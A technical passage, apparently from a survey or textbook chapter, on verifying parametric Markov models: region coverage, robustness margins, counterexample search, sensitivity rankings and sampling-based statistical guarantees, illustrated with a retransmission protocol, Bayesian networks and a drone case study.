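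By then the program has divided the three undecided parts into 12 small squares, which it lists as unknown without checking them. On the map, these squares form an L in the corner where both channels are worst.

The region contains failures even though the program reported "0% unsafe". At pK = pL = 0.1, for example, P(error) is 0.9976, which violates even this weak guarantee. According to the solution function, the guarantee fails wherever pK·pL is below about 0.0209. This area makes up 0.7% of the region and lies entirely in the unknown part. Storm's verification mode, run on the same region, correctly reports that not all values satisfy the guarantee.

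Another round of checks would prove seven of the 12 small squares safe and raise the safe share to 98.05%. The unsafe share would still be 0%, because each of the other five squares contains both safe and unsafe values. A user can request more rounds with the option `--partitioning:terminationCondition`, where a value of 0.01 sets the target to 99%. Only boxes marked safe support a safety claim, so an unknown box needs the same caution as an unsafe one.

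### Why coverage is not a probability of being safe

The safe percentage of a map measures volume, so a map that is 95% safe does not mean that the system is safe with probability 0.95. The percentage also depends on the region chosen for the map. For the same channels and the guarantee P(error) ≤ 0.01, only about 2.5% of the region is safe when the reliabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, but all of it is safe when they range from 0.85 to 0.95. The true reliabilities may also be much more likely to lie in one part of the region than in another, which the percentage does not reflect.

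The percentage also depends on the scale used for each parameter. An engineer who describes a component by the logarithm of its failure rate will get a different percentage from one who describes the same component by the rate itself.

Volume is especially misleading when there are many parameters. Suppose a system with eight parameters fails only when every one of them is in the worse half of its range. The failures then fill 1/256 of the volume, about 0.4%, so a program with a target of 95% can stop without examining any of them. An unknown part with a small volume can also be very wide. With eight parameters, a box with 5% of the volume can span 69% of every parameter's range, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05.

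### Measuring the distance to the nearest failure

The margin avoids some of these problems because it starts from the nominal values rather than from a region someone has to choose. Let v₀ be the nominal values and d(v, v₀) the distance between them and another instantiation v. The margin is the largest ε for which the guarantee holds at every valid v with d(v, v₀) ≤ ε.

For the retransmission protocol, the solution function gives the margin exactly. The guarantee P(error) ≤ 0.01 requires

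(1 − (1 − pK·pL)^5)² ≥ 0.99.

Taking the square root and rearranging gives (1 − pK·pL)^5 ≤ 0.00501, so 1 − pK·pL ≤ 0.3467 and

pK·pL ≥ 0.6533.

The nominal product is 0.81. If both channels get worse together, each can fall to √0.6533, or about 0.808. If only one gets worse and the other stays at 0.9, it can fall to 0.6533/0.9, or about 0.726.

A margin means little unless its measure is stated, since the same boundary gives several different numbers:

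| Measure of the deviation | Margin |
|---|---|
| Largest change in either reliability, both free to change | 0.092 |
| Change in one reliability, the other fixed at 0.9 | 0.174 |
| Euclidean (straight-line) distance in the plane of pK and pL | 0.130 |
| Factor by which both loss probabilities rise together | 1.92 |

The margin of 0.092 and the factor of 1.92 both describe the point where each channel loses about 19% of its messages instead of 10%, though the margin may sound small and the factor large.

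The best measure of distance to the nearest failure depends on how the errors could arise. If the parameters' intervals are estimated from data, together they form a box, so the natural measure is the largest change in any parameter. If the same interference could affect both channels, the margin calculated by varying one channel alone is too large.

In states with more than two possible next steps, the analyst also has to decide how to adjust the other probabilities when one changes. A common rule scales the others by the same factor. If a state has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first rises to 0.6, the others become 0.24 and 0.16. A different rule, such as taking the 0.1 entirely from the second probability, can give a different margin.

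### Bounding the margin from both sides

Large models seldom have a usable formula, but a program can still trap the margin between two numbers. A box around the nominal values that is proved safe gives a lower bound, and any instantiation that violates the guarantee gives an upper bound. The table shows this for the protocol, with the deviation applied to both channels:

| Deviation | P(error) with both channels at their lowest | What follows |
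|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0033 | the margin is at least 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.0121 | the margin is below 0.1 |
| 0.075 | 0.0066 | the margin is at least 0.075 |
| 0.0875 | 0.0090 | the margin is at least 0.0875 |
| 0.09375 | 0.0105 | the margin is below 0.09375 |

Once the margin has both a lower and an upper bound, each new test halves the gap between them. This is easy for the protocol because the worst value in every box occurs at a known corner. In general, lifting may neither prove a box safe nor produce a violation, and the program then has to split the box or search it for a counterexample. If neither works within the available time, the result is an interval for the margin, and a cautious engineer should use its lower end.

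Boxes give looser bounds when the margin is measured by Euclidean distance. A safe box that extends by h in every direction contains the ball of radius h, so the Euclidean margin is at least h. But if the nearest failure is just beyond a corner of the box, the true margin can be up to √n times h for n parameters, or ten times h for 100 parameters.

### Searching for a counterexample

Looking for a violation means looking for parameter values that satisfy the negated guarantee, which is a feasibility problem. Programs written to find good designs can therefore also find failures if the user reverses the objective.

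Particle swarm optimisation keeps a group of candidate points and moves each one towards the best points found so far. It needs only the probability at each candidate, which an ordinary model checker can compute. According to Jansen and colleagues, the method can handle millions of states but loses efficiency beyond roughly ten parameters.

Gradient descent uses more information. At the current point it computes how the probability changes with each parameter, then moves all the parameters in the direction that improves the result fastest. Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, show how to do this without the solution function. If x(s) is the probability of reaching the target from state s, its derivative x′(s) with respect to one parameter satisfies

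x′(s) = Σ [P′(s, s′) · x(s′) + P(s, s′) · x′(s′)],

where P′ is the derivative of the transition probability. With the current parameter values filled in, this is an ordinary system of linear equations. The program solves one system for the probabilities and one more for each parameter, so a step with 1,000 parameters takes 1,001 systems, each with one equation per state.

Heck and colleagues compared several versions of gradient descent from machine learning. The best one keeps a running average of past gradients and uses only its sign, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount. If a parameter would leave its allowed range, the method sets it to the nearest valid value. This version often found a solution at least ten times as fast as particle swarms or an earlier method based on convex programming.

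Sequential convex programming treats the search as an optimisation problem in which both the parameters and the states' probabilities are unknown. The difficulty lies in products such as x · p₁, where x is a parameter and p₁ is the probability of reaching the target from state 1. Jansen and colleagues describe the method as a loop:

1. Guess values for all the unknowns.
2. Replace each product by its linear approximation near the guess. For the guess x̂ and p̂₁, this is x̂·p̂₁ + p̂₁·(x − x̂) + x̂·(p₁ − p̂₁).
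3. Solve the resulting linear program, but allow only small changes, because the approximation is poor far from the guess. The program may also violate some constraints at a penalty, so that a solution always exists.
4. Run an ordinary model checker with the new parameter values. If the true probability has improved, continue from there. Otherwise, go back and allow only smaller changes.

The model-checking step guarantees that any reported solution is correct and speeds up the search by several orders of magnitude. The earlier *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) first solved a related optimisation problem to get a valid starting point, and handled models with up to 100,000 states. *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) applied the newer methods to satellite collision avoidance, using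 models with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters.

All these searches have two weaknesses as ways of measuring the margin. They can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the result worse although a better one exists further away, so finding no violation does not prove safety. They also return any violation they find, not necessarily the nearest. For the protocol, pK = pL = 0.1 is a valid counterexample to P(error) ≤ 0.01, but it only shows that the margin is below 0.8. A simple remedy is to search again in a slightly smaller box around the nominal values after each violation, until the search finds none. According to Storm's documentation, its gradient search does not accept a region, so this remedy requires its other search method, which is based on lifting.

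### Comparing the margin with the data

The margin also shows how much testing is enough. Suppose again that 90% of the test messages get through on each channel, and that the engineer allows each range a 2.5% chance of missing the true value. The range from n trials extends √(ln(80) / (2n)) on either side of 0.9. The guarantee holds throughout the resulting box if this is at most 0.0918, which gives

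n ≥ ln(80) / (2 · 0.0918²) ≈ 260.2.

So 261 trials per channel would be enough, compared with the 1,000 in the earlier example. With 100 trials, each range would extend by 0.148, and this method could not establish the guarantee. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials required.

Seventy-three trials per channel are too few, although they would seem to be enough based on the one-channel margin of 0.174. After 73 trials, both reliabilities could be as low as 0.727 at once, and P(error) would then be about 0.046, more than four times the limit.

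### The smallest change that reverses a result

Work on Bayesian networks has studied the same distance from the other side. A doctor or engineer has a network whose answer is unacceptable and wants the smallest change in its probabilities that makes the answer acceptable. Salmani and Katoen (2023), in *Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, give the example of a person who tests positive for COVID-19 on both an antigen and a PCR test. In their network, the probability that this person is not infected is 0.0111, and the requirement is at most 0.009. Let p be the probability that the antigen test detects an infection with symptoms, originally 0.72, and q the probability that the PCR test detects an infection, originally 0.95. The solution function is

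361 / (34900·p·q + 8758·q + 361).

Improving only the PCR test cannot meet the requirement, because the probability is still 0.0105 when q = 1. Improving only the antigen test would require p ≈ 0.948. If the PCR test also improves to q = 0.975, p ≈ 0.917 is enough.

When several probabilities are changed together, each can often change less. In their earlier paper, Salmani and Katoen describe a farmer who uses a urine test and a blood test on cows. A cow that tests negative on both still has a 45% chance of being pregnant, and the farmer wants this below 20%. The tests miss a pregnancy with probabilities 0.36 and 0.27. SamIam, an established tool for Bayesian networks, suggests lowering the first to 0.110 or the second to 0.083. The requirement depends only on the product of the two probabilities, which either change reduces to about 0.030. Lowering both by 0.137 has the same effect, whereas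 the smaller of SamIam's two changes is 0.187.

The 2023 method starts with a small box around the original values. If lifting proves that no value in the box meets the requirement, the program enlarges the box. If the result is unclear, it splits the box. As soon as it finds a part in which every value meets the requirement, it picks the point there closest to the original values. This brackets the distance as described above, since the rejected boxes show that no smaller change works. Salmani and Katoen report that the method is feasible for networks with about 100 variables and up to eight parameters. Unlike earlier tools, it allows a parameter to appear in several of the network's probability tables. In the earlier paper, a plain search for acceptable values, with no guarantee that the change is minimal, handled up to 853 parameters.

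The user sets the precision with a coverage factor η between 0 and 1. The result can miss the best solution by up to (1 − η) times the largest possible distance, which is at most √n in Euclidean terms for n probabilities. With n = 2 and η = 0.9, this tolerance is 0.14, which is more than the whole Euclidean margin of the retransmission protocol. Raising η to 0.99 reduces the tolerance to 0.014.

Salmani and Katoen also support the Chan–Darwiche distance, which compares two networks by the proportional changes in the probabilities of their individual outcomes. For one biased coin, it equals the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Lowering a reliability from 0.9 to 0.808 changes the odds from 9 to about 4.2, a distance of 0.76. Lowering one from 0.999 to 0.998 gives almost the same distance, 0.69, because the failure probability doubles. For rare failures, this distance is often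 closer to what an engineer means by a large error. Changing a probability from zero to any positive value gives an infinite distance, so the measure can't be used to size the error of leaving out a possible transition. It is also much harder to compute in general (NP-complete), although simple formulas exist for some cases.

Model repair applies the same idea to a Markov model that violates its specification, changing some of its transition probabilities so that the model satisfies it. Jansen and colleagues explain that this reduces to a feasibility problem, which involves adding parameters to the probabilities that may change and then searching for values that satisfy the specification.

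Model repair looks for the smallest change that makes an unsafe model safe, while a margin calculation looks for the smallest change that makes a safe model unsafe. An imperfect search matters more for the margin. A repair that is larger than necessary still works, but if a search for the nearest failure finds one further away, the reported margin is too large, and someone may rely on safety that does not exist. A margin therefore needs a proof that the nearer values are safe, while for a repair it is enough to check the final model.

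### Deviations that add new behaviour

None of these distances covers transitions missing from the model. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterpart of the margin that covers them, for systems without probabilities. The method adds transitions to the model of the environment and computes the largest sets of additions under which the system remains safe. The result is usually several sets instead of one number, because two additions can each be harmless alone but dangerous together.

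In one case study, Meira-Góes and colleagues examine the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw led to fatal overdoses. The X-ray beam must fire only when a component called the flattener is in place. If the nurse follows the expected sequence of keys, the models of the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, both satisfy this requirement, so ordinary verification shows no difference between them. But the Therac-25 tolerates fewer deviations from the expected sequence, and comparing the two machines' sets of safe deviations exposes the software bug. After the researchers fix the bug in the model, both machines tolerate the same deviations.

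## Ranking which assumptions matter most

The margin is how far the assumptions can be off before the guarantee fails. An engineer who has time to check only some of the assumptions also needs to know which to check first. Ranking them usually starts with the derivative, the rate at which the result changes when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed.

### Differentiating the equations

The gradient search described earlier computes derivatives by differentiating the model's linear equations. The same method works for expected costs. Let r(s) be the cost of one visit to state s, such as the time it takes, and let x(s) be the expected total cost from s until the system stops. Then

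x(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′).

For a reachability probability, all the costs are 0 and x is 1 at the targets. If the costs do not depend on a parameter v, differentiating both sides with respect to v gives

x′(s) = Σ P′(s, s′) · x(s′) + Σ P(s, s′) · x′(s′).

As before, each parameter adds one more system of linear equations to solve.

The derivative of the probability of reaching the target is a sum over all states. Each state contributes its expected number of visits times the effect of the parameter on a single visit. In the small chain with the solution function x(1 − y) / (1 − xy), at x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the system visits s1 about 1.099 times on average. Raising x moves probability from immediate failure to s2, from which the system reaches the target with probability 0.989. The derivative with respect to x is therefore 1.099 · 0.989, or about 1.087. The same calculation for y gives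 −0.109, so the result is ten times as sensitive to x as to y.

The expected number of visits to each state is the same whichever parameter changes, so a program can compute these numbers once by solving one extra system of equations. It can then get each derivative from a weighted sum over the states where that parameter occurs.

### A grid world with five terrains

A parameter can have a large derivative and still not need more data. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vehicle that collects a package and takes it to a warehouse along a fixed route. The ground has five types of terrain, and on each the vehicle slips with some probability and fails to move. An engineer estimates these probabilities from samples and wants to know the expected number of steps.

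The travel time is 25.51 steps with the estimated probabilities and 21.62 with the true ones. The last two columns of the table show how fast the estimated travel time changes with each slipping probability and how much one more sample would change an upper bound on the travel time.

| Terrain | True probability | Estimate | Samples | Derivative of travel time | Change in upper bound per sample |
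|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

One more sample of terrain 1 tightens the bound about 40 times as much as one more sample of terrain 4, even though terrain 4 has the largest derivative. Terrain 3 has the second-largest estimation error but doesn't affect the bound, because the route never crosses it.

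The figures correspond to a route with four moves on terrain 1, one on terrain 2, five on terrain 4 and three on terrain 5. A move that fails with probability v takes 1 / (1 − v) attempts on average, so the expected travel time is

4/(1 − v₁) + 1/(1 − v₂) + 5/(1 − v₄) + 3/(1 − v₅).

Terrain 4 has the largest derivative because the vehicle makes the most moves there and slips often. But 60 samples already limit its slipping probability to about 0.69 at 90% confidence. Terrain 1 has only 12 samples, so its slipping probability could be as high as about 0.85 at the same confidence, and the four moves there would then take 27 steps. The wrong estimate for terrain 1 also accounts for 2.67 of the 3.89 steps of error in the original answer, so the advice to sample terrain 1 was right in this example.

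To compute the last column, Badings and colleagues replace each slipping probability with an interval whose width depends on the number of samples, and treat the sample sizes as the parameters. They assume that adding a sample doesn't change the estimate. A linear program finds the worst probabilities in the intervals, which give the upper bound. Its solution shows which interval limits determine the worst case, and the method differentiates the equations for those limits. The derivative may not exist if the worst case is not unique, or if more limits meet at that point than are needed to determine it.

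Badings and colleagues also tested this as a way to plan experiments. In a grid world with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters, they repeatedly chose one parameter to sample further. Choosing the parameter with the strongest effect on the bound brought the bound towards the true value faster than sampling evenly or choosing the widest interval. It was also faster than choosing by interval width multiplied by the expected number of visits to the states concerned.

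### Finding the largest derivatives in a big model

An engineer who can investigate only ten assumptions needs to know which ten parameters have the highest derivatives, not the values of all 10,000 derivatives. Badings and colleagues find the k parameters with the highest derivatives by solving one optimisation problem. It assigns each parameter a variable that is 0 or 1, requires exactly k variables to be 1, and maximises the sum of the selected derivatives. Problems with 0-or-1 variables are often hard to solve, but here the variables can take any value between 0 and 1 without changing the maximum, because shifting weight to a parameter with a lower derivative never increases the sum. The problem is then a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

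"Highest" here means most positive. To find the assumptions with the largest effects in either direction, an engineer has to run the program once for the highest derivatives and once for the lowest.

The table gives times in seconds for some of their grid worlds. In the last row, the probabilities are intervals and the parameters are sample sizes.

| States | Parameters | Solving the model | All derivatives | Highest one | Highest ten |
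|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 921 | 1.9 | 20 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 80,000 | 1,000 | 26 | 613 | 49 | 58 |
| 80,000 | 9,831 | 26 | 5,650 (estimate) | 348 | 1,344 |
| 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 | 37,078 (estimate) | 1,550 | 1,617 |
| 20,000, with intervals | 1,000 | 340 | 160 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Badings and colleagues extrapolated the estimated entries from the time for ten parameters. With 1,280,000 states and 10,000 parameters, solving the model itself exceeded the one-hour limit. Computing all the derivatives takes a long time partly because the program solves a separate system of equations for each parameter. Computing the expected visits once would avoid most of that work, so the table overstates the advantage of computing only the top k derivatives.

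### When a straight line misleads

Using a derivative to predict where the guarantee will fail can be accurate for one parameter and badly wrong for another. In the small chain, the probability of reaching the target is 0.890 and the guarantee requires at least 0.75. For x, a straight line with slope 1.087 predicts failure at x = 0.771, close to the true value of 0.769. For y, the same method predicts failure at y = 1.39. No probability can be that high, so y appears unable to break the guarantee, but the guarantee fails at y = 0.667.

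The retransmission protocol gives an even worse forecast. The derivative of P(error) with respect to pK is

−10 · pL · (1 − pK·pL)⁴ · (1 − (1 − pK·pL)⁵),

which is about −0.0117 at pK = pL = 0.9. P(error) is 0.000495 there and may rise by 0.0095 before it reaches the limit of 0.01. Dividing 0.0095 by 0.0117 gives 0.81, so the line predicts that pK can fall to about 0.09. In fact the guarantee fails at 0.726, the value calculated earlier. The forecast makes the margin look almost five times as large as it is.

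The straight-line estimate is inaccurate because the error probability curves upwards as pK falls. A chunk is lost only if five attempts fail in a row, so P(error) grows roughly with the fifth power of an attempt's failure probability. At pK = 0.726, the slope is 11 times as steep as at the nominal value. Adding the second derivative improves the estimate, but it still puts the pK at which the guarantee fails too low, at about 0.656.

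In systems with backups and retries, each assumption often seems to matter little at the nominal values because the backups work there. The derivative becomes large only once the backups start to fail as well.

### Bounds for small changes in many probabilities

Some researchers use derivatives to estimate the effect of changing many transition probabilities at once. In *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, Chen, Feng and colleagues measure the size of such a change as the largest change in any transition, the largest total change at any state, or the total change over the whole chain.

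For the first two measures, Chen and colleagues compute the exact worst case in polynomial time, because the worst change at one state does not limit the changes at others. When the limit applies to the total change across the whole chain, a larger change at one state leaves less for the rest. They show that this version is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem not known to be in NP when they wrote.

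The worst case is much easier to estimate for very small changes. Suppose the transition probabilities at one state can change by a total of δ. The most damaging change moves δ/2 from the transition with the lowest derivative to the one with the highest. The result then changes by about κδ, where κ is half the difference between the two derivatives. If δ limits the total change across all states, κ is the largest of these values at any state. If δ limits the change at each state separately, κ is their sum. Computing κ takes time proportional to at most the cube of the model's size.

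Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, tested this kind of estimate on Zeroconf, a protocol by which a new device chooses a network address. The device sends up to four probes to check whether another device already uses the address. In their model, each probe or its reply is lost with probability 0.25, and the device avoids a collision with probability 0.999024. When the loss probability rises to 0.253, the estimated limit on the change in the probability of avoiding a collision is 0.000047, and the true change is 0.000048.

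That error is trivial, but it shows that κδ is an estimate, not a strict bound, and the error grows with the size of the change. If half of the messages are lost, the linear estimate gives a collision probability of about 0.005, while solving the model gives 0.015.

In *Asymptotic Perturbation Bounds for Probabilistic Model Checking with Empirically Determined Probability Parameters*, Su, Feng and colleagues also estimate that if the result may change by at most d, the parameters can change by about d/κ. The same division gave 0.09 for the protocol. Su and colleagues prove only that the estimate becomes accurate as d shrinks to zero. Their second-order correction makes the estimate worse here, because it turns the protocol's margin negative. These formulas are useful when measurement errors are known to be tiny, but they can't replace a proof that covers the whole plausible range.

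### Bounds for changes of any size

Bayesian networks have a bound that holds for large changes too. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, start with the derivative. If q is the probability of interest and p is one of the network's parameters, then

|dq/dp| ≤ q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The right-hand side grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, and their example shows that the derivative can become that large. Suppose X is true with probability ε and Y with probability 1 − ε, and someone learns that X and Y have the same value. Y is then true with probability 0.5, however small ε is. But if X's initial probability drops from ε to 0 while Y's stays the same, the probability of Y after learning this drops from 0.5 to 0.

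Proportional sensitivity avoids this problem by measuring the percentage change in the result for each 1% change in the parameter. Chan and Darwiche prove that this ratio is at most 2 for very small changes if p is no greater than 0.5.

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). If the odds of a parameter change by some factor, however large, the odds of the result change by at most the same factor. For example, one network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone has tampered with a fire alarm, given a report of people leaving the building and no sign of smoke. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 increases that probability to 0.65. The result rises by 0.15 and the parameter by only 0.016, but the odds of both rise by nearly the same factor, just under 1.9.

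An engineer can use this rule to dismiss assumptions without solving the model again. The protocol breaks its guarantee only if the odds of an error rise about 20-fold. If a parameter occurs only once and the plausible error in its estimate changes its odds by less than about 20-fold, it cannot break the guarantee on its own.

Shared parameters need more care because each use can multiply the odds of an error by the same factor. The protocol may use channel K ten times, so a total factor of 20 allows only about 1.35 per use, the tenth root of 20. The rule therefore guarantees safety only for pK down to about 0.87. This is far from the true limit of 0.726, but unlike the straight line, it doesn't overstate how far pK can safely fall.

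### Four rankings compared

Suppose the engineer also assumes that the sender crashes before it starts with probability c, which is 0.00001 in the original model. In tests, 45 of 50 messages got through on channel K and 900 of 1,000 on channel L, and the sender started 1,000 times without a crash. With a separate 95% confidence range for each probability, pK could be as low as 0.708, pL as low as 0.857, and c as high as 0.003. The table compares four ways to rank the assumptions, ignoring signs.

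| | pK | pL | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1.00 |
| Proportional sensitivity | 21 | 21 | 0.02 |
| Derivative × plausible error | 0.0023 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |
| Plausible error ÷ one-at-a-time margin | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| P(error) at the worst plausible value | 0.0125 | 0.0013 | 0.0035 |

An assumption is critical if a plausible error in it would break the guarantee. The last row shows that only pK is critical here, since P(error) may not exceed 0.01.

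The derivative is largest for the crash probability c, because every crash causes an error, while retries make up for most lost messages. But the derivative doesn't account for how wrong each probability could be.

Proportional sensitivity ranks the two channels equally, far above c. It also depends on whether the engineer describes a channel by its reliability or by its loss probability. A 1% change in K's reliability is a 9% change in its loss probability, so K's sensitivity drops from 21 to about 2 if the parameter is the loss probability.

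Multiplying the derivative by the plausible error accounts for data quality and separates the well-tested channel from the poorly tested one. It still ranks c first because it treats the effect of pK as linear. With a linear effect, the worst plausible value of pK would raise P(error) to only 0.0028.

The fourth ranking divides each parameter's plausible error by how far that parameter can change, with the others fixed, before the guarantee fails. A ratio above 1 marks a critical assumption. Computing this ratio takes more work than computing a derivative, because the program has to find the point of failure, or at least check the worst value in each range. For a model with thousands of parameters, a sensible compromise is to order the checks by derivative times plausible error. If the model has retries or backups, a low score should not be a reason to skip a check.

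### Failures that need two wrong assumptions

Even the fourth ranking can miss a serious problem, because it changes only one assumption at a time. Suppose an accident happens only if two independent safeguards both fail. The model gives each a failure probability of 0.01, but either could plausibly be as high as 0.2. The guarantee is that the probability of an accident is at most 0.005.

The nominal probability is 0.0001. If only one safeguard is worse than assumed, it rises to at most 0.2 · 0.01 = 0.002, so neither assumption is critical. If both are worse, it rises to 0.04, eight times the limit. With a and b for the two failure probabilities, the increase is

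b · Δa + a · Δb + Δa · Δb = 0.0019 + 0.0019 + 0.0361.

The last term accounts for nine-tenths of the increase, but it is zero whenever either of the two changes is zero, so an analysis that varies the parameters one at a time cannot detect it.

Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, found a similar problem in their fire-alarm network. When there is smoke and people are leaving the building, the probability of tampering is 2.87%, and the user wants it to be at most 1%. Changing several numbers together in the table for the alarm's behaviour can achieve this, but changing any single one cannot, so a user who tests them one at a time might conclude that the table is irrelevant.

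The formula for an event's probability never multiplies two numbers from the same table, so the effects of changing them add up, and several small changes can together break the guarantee without a term like Δa · Δb. Such terms do arise between numbers in different tables, but Chan and Darwiche say that the computation needed to include more tables limits their method in practice to a few at a time. Testing every pair of parameters also quickly becomes computationally demanding, since 100 parameters form 4,950 pairs, and it may miss a failure that needs three or more errors at once.

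It is usually better to start by testing all the plausible errors together. De Cooman and colleagues do this for Markov chains in which every transition probability varies within its own set, and the computation their method needs grows only linearly with the number of time steps. Region verification does the same for shared parameters. If the guarantee holds throughout the box of plausible values, none of the assumptions the box covers is critical, alone or in combination.

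If the guarantee fails in the box, the engineer can return one parameter at a time to its nominal value and let the others vary. In the protocol with crashes, P(error) reaches 0.0217 when all three assumptions are at their worst:

| Returned to its nominal value | Highest P(error) |
|---|---|
| pK | 0.0042 |
| pL | 0.0155 |
| c | 0.0187 |

Of the three assumptions, channel K is the only one where better data alone can bring the system within its limit. If only pK varies, it can fall to 0.726, and 61 test messages would be enough to rule out anything lower if 90% of them arrived. A more realistic target is 0.790, the lowest pK can be when the other two assumptions are at their worst. Ruling out anything below that would take 153 messages at the same arrival rate.

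## Sampling when there are many parameters

Splitting a region into boxes becomes impractical when a model has many parameters, since halving each of 20 ranges gives about a million boxes. With sampling, the analyst instead puts a probability distribution on the parameters, draws instantiations from it at random and runs an ordinary model checker on each one. The results give a statistical upper bound on how much of the distribution is unsafe, but they don't cover every value in the region.

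### A bound from draws that all pass

Let the unsafe fraction be the probability that a random draw violates the guarantee, and suppose it is greater than ε. Each draw then passes with probability below 1 − ε, so N independent draws all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. If the analyst chooses N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ η,

then an unbroken run of N passes would be a coincidence with a probability of at most η. After such a run, the analyst can claim with confidence 1 − η that the unsafe fraction is at most ε. Solving for N gives

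N ≥ ln η / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, N is 688. If all 688 draws pass, then with 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of the distribution is unsafe. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" refers to the 99.9% and "approximately" to the 1%.

Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of draws, from 688 to 1,375, but dividing the unsafe fraction ε by ten takes about ten times as many. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters or states. A larger model takes longer to check, but 688 draws are enough whether it has two parameters or 900.

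### When some draws fail

A single failed draw refutes the guarantee for the region as a whole, but the analyst may still want to limit the unsafe fraction. If k of the N draws fail, the limit is the ε that solves

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i) = η,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 688 draws and 99.9% confidence, it gives:

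| Draws that fail | Unsafe fraction is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 3.5% |

To keep the limit at 1%, the analyst needs 920 draws if one of them fails and 1,119 if two do. The analyst has to fix the number of draws in advance. Someone who sees one failure in 688 draws and then adds 232 more has had two chances to reach a wrong conclusion, and can claim only 99.8% confidence. Changing the design after a failure also requires a new set of draws.

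### The scenario approach

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to parametric MDPs. It uses scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. Here the solution is the lowest threshold that every drawn instantiation satisfies, which is the highest probability among the draws. With 1,000 draws, we can be 99% confident that at least 99.54% of the distribution lies at or below that value. The analyst only needs to be able to draw from the distribution, not to write it down, and the parameters may depend on one another in any way.

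For a threshold fixed in advance, their formula divides η by the number of draws, which makes it more cautious than Clopper–Pearson. If 20 of 100 draws fail, the formula gives 90% confidence that at least 65% of the distribution is safe, while Clopper–Pearson gives 74%. An earlier version of the work, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (2019), contained a technical error, and the more cautious formula is part of the correction.

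The main case study is a drone that carries a payload across a valley with obstacles. The wind differs between zones and changes during the day, and 900 parameters describe its effects. The model has about 10,000 states. A draw represents one day's weather, and it passes if some policy gets the drone safely to its goal with probability at least 0.9. Drawing and checking 5,000 days took 9.5 minutes. The table shows the results for three assumptions about the weather, with 99.99% confidence in each figure:

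| Weather | Requirement met on at least | Not met on at least |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions equally likely | 90.6% of days | 5.4% of days |
| Northward wind twice as likely | 77.0% | 16.8% |
| Westward wind twice as likely | 76.8% | 16.9% |

The drone and the valley are the same in every row. Changing only the distribution more than triples the share of days on which the mission is known to be too risky.

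Badings and colleagues let the drone use a different policy for each draw because they assume it observes the weather before acting. Their figures therefore support the weaker guarantee (∀v ∃policy), and only for most values of v. To test a controller that does not know the parameters, the analyst should fix the policy first and then draw fresh instantiations.

Sampling is less useful for models with few parameters. On a NAND circuit with two parameters, lifting had proved that the requirement holds in 21.8% of the parameter space and fails in 73.3%. Badings and colleagues used 25,000 uniform draws, which took about 100 seconds, and found that the requirement holds in at least 23.6% of the space and fails in at least 73.3%. The totals are similar, but lifting also identifies which values are safe.

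### What the draws can miss

Suppose the earlier system, which fails only when every parameter is in the worse half of its range, has 20 parameters instead of eight. If the analyst draws each parameter independently and uniformly, the unsafe fraction is about one in a million, and 688 draws will all pass 99.9% of the time. The analyst then correctly concludes that at most 1% of this distribution is unsafe. But if storms push all 20 parameters into their worse halves on 2% of days, the system violates its guarantee on at least 2% of days. The analyst would almost certainly discover this by drawing from the true joint distribution, but not by drawing each parameter independently.

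The unsafe 1% can also raise the overall risk far above the threshold. Suppose the guarantee is that the probability of an accident is at most one in a million, and that it holds for 99% of the distribution. In the remaining 1% an accident could be certain, so the overall probability of an accident could be as high as about 1%. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the unsafe fraction is at most one in a million would take about 6.9 million draws without a failure. Sampling is therefore a poor way to support guarantees about very rare events, unless the analyst can also bound the probability of the event at the unsafe values.

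### Fitting a polynomial to the draws

A count of passes and failures discards the probabilities that the model checker computed. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, by Liu, Turrini and colleagues, uses them to approximate the solution function of a Markov chain (the 2023 paper covers chains only). In August 2026, Chi and colleagues published an extended version for MDPs. It works as follows:

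1. Choose the degree of a polynomial in the parameters, usually a low one.
2. Draw instantiations and compute the probability of interest for each.
3. Solve a linear program for the coefficients that make the largest error on the draws as small as possible. That error is λ.

The polynomial is then within λ of the true function on all but a fraction ε of the distribution, with confidence 1 − η, if the number of draws is at least

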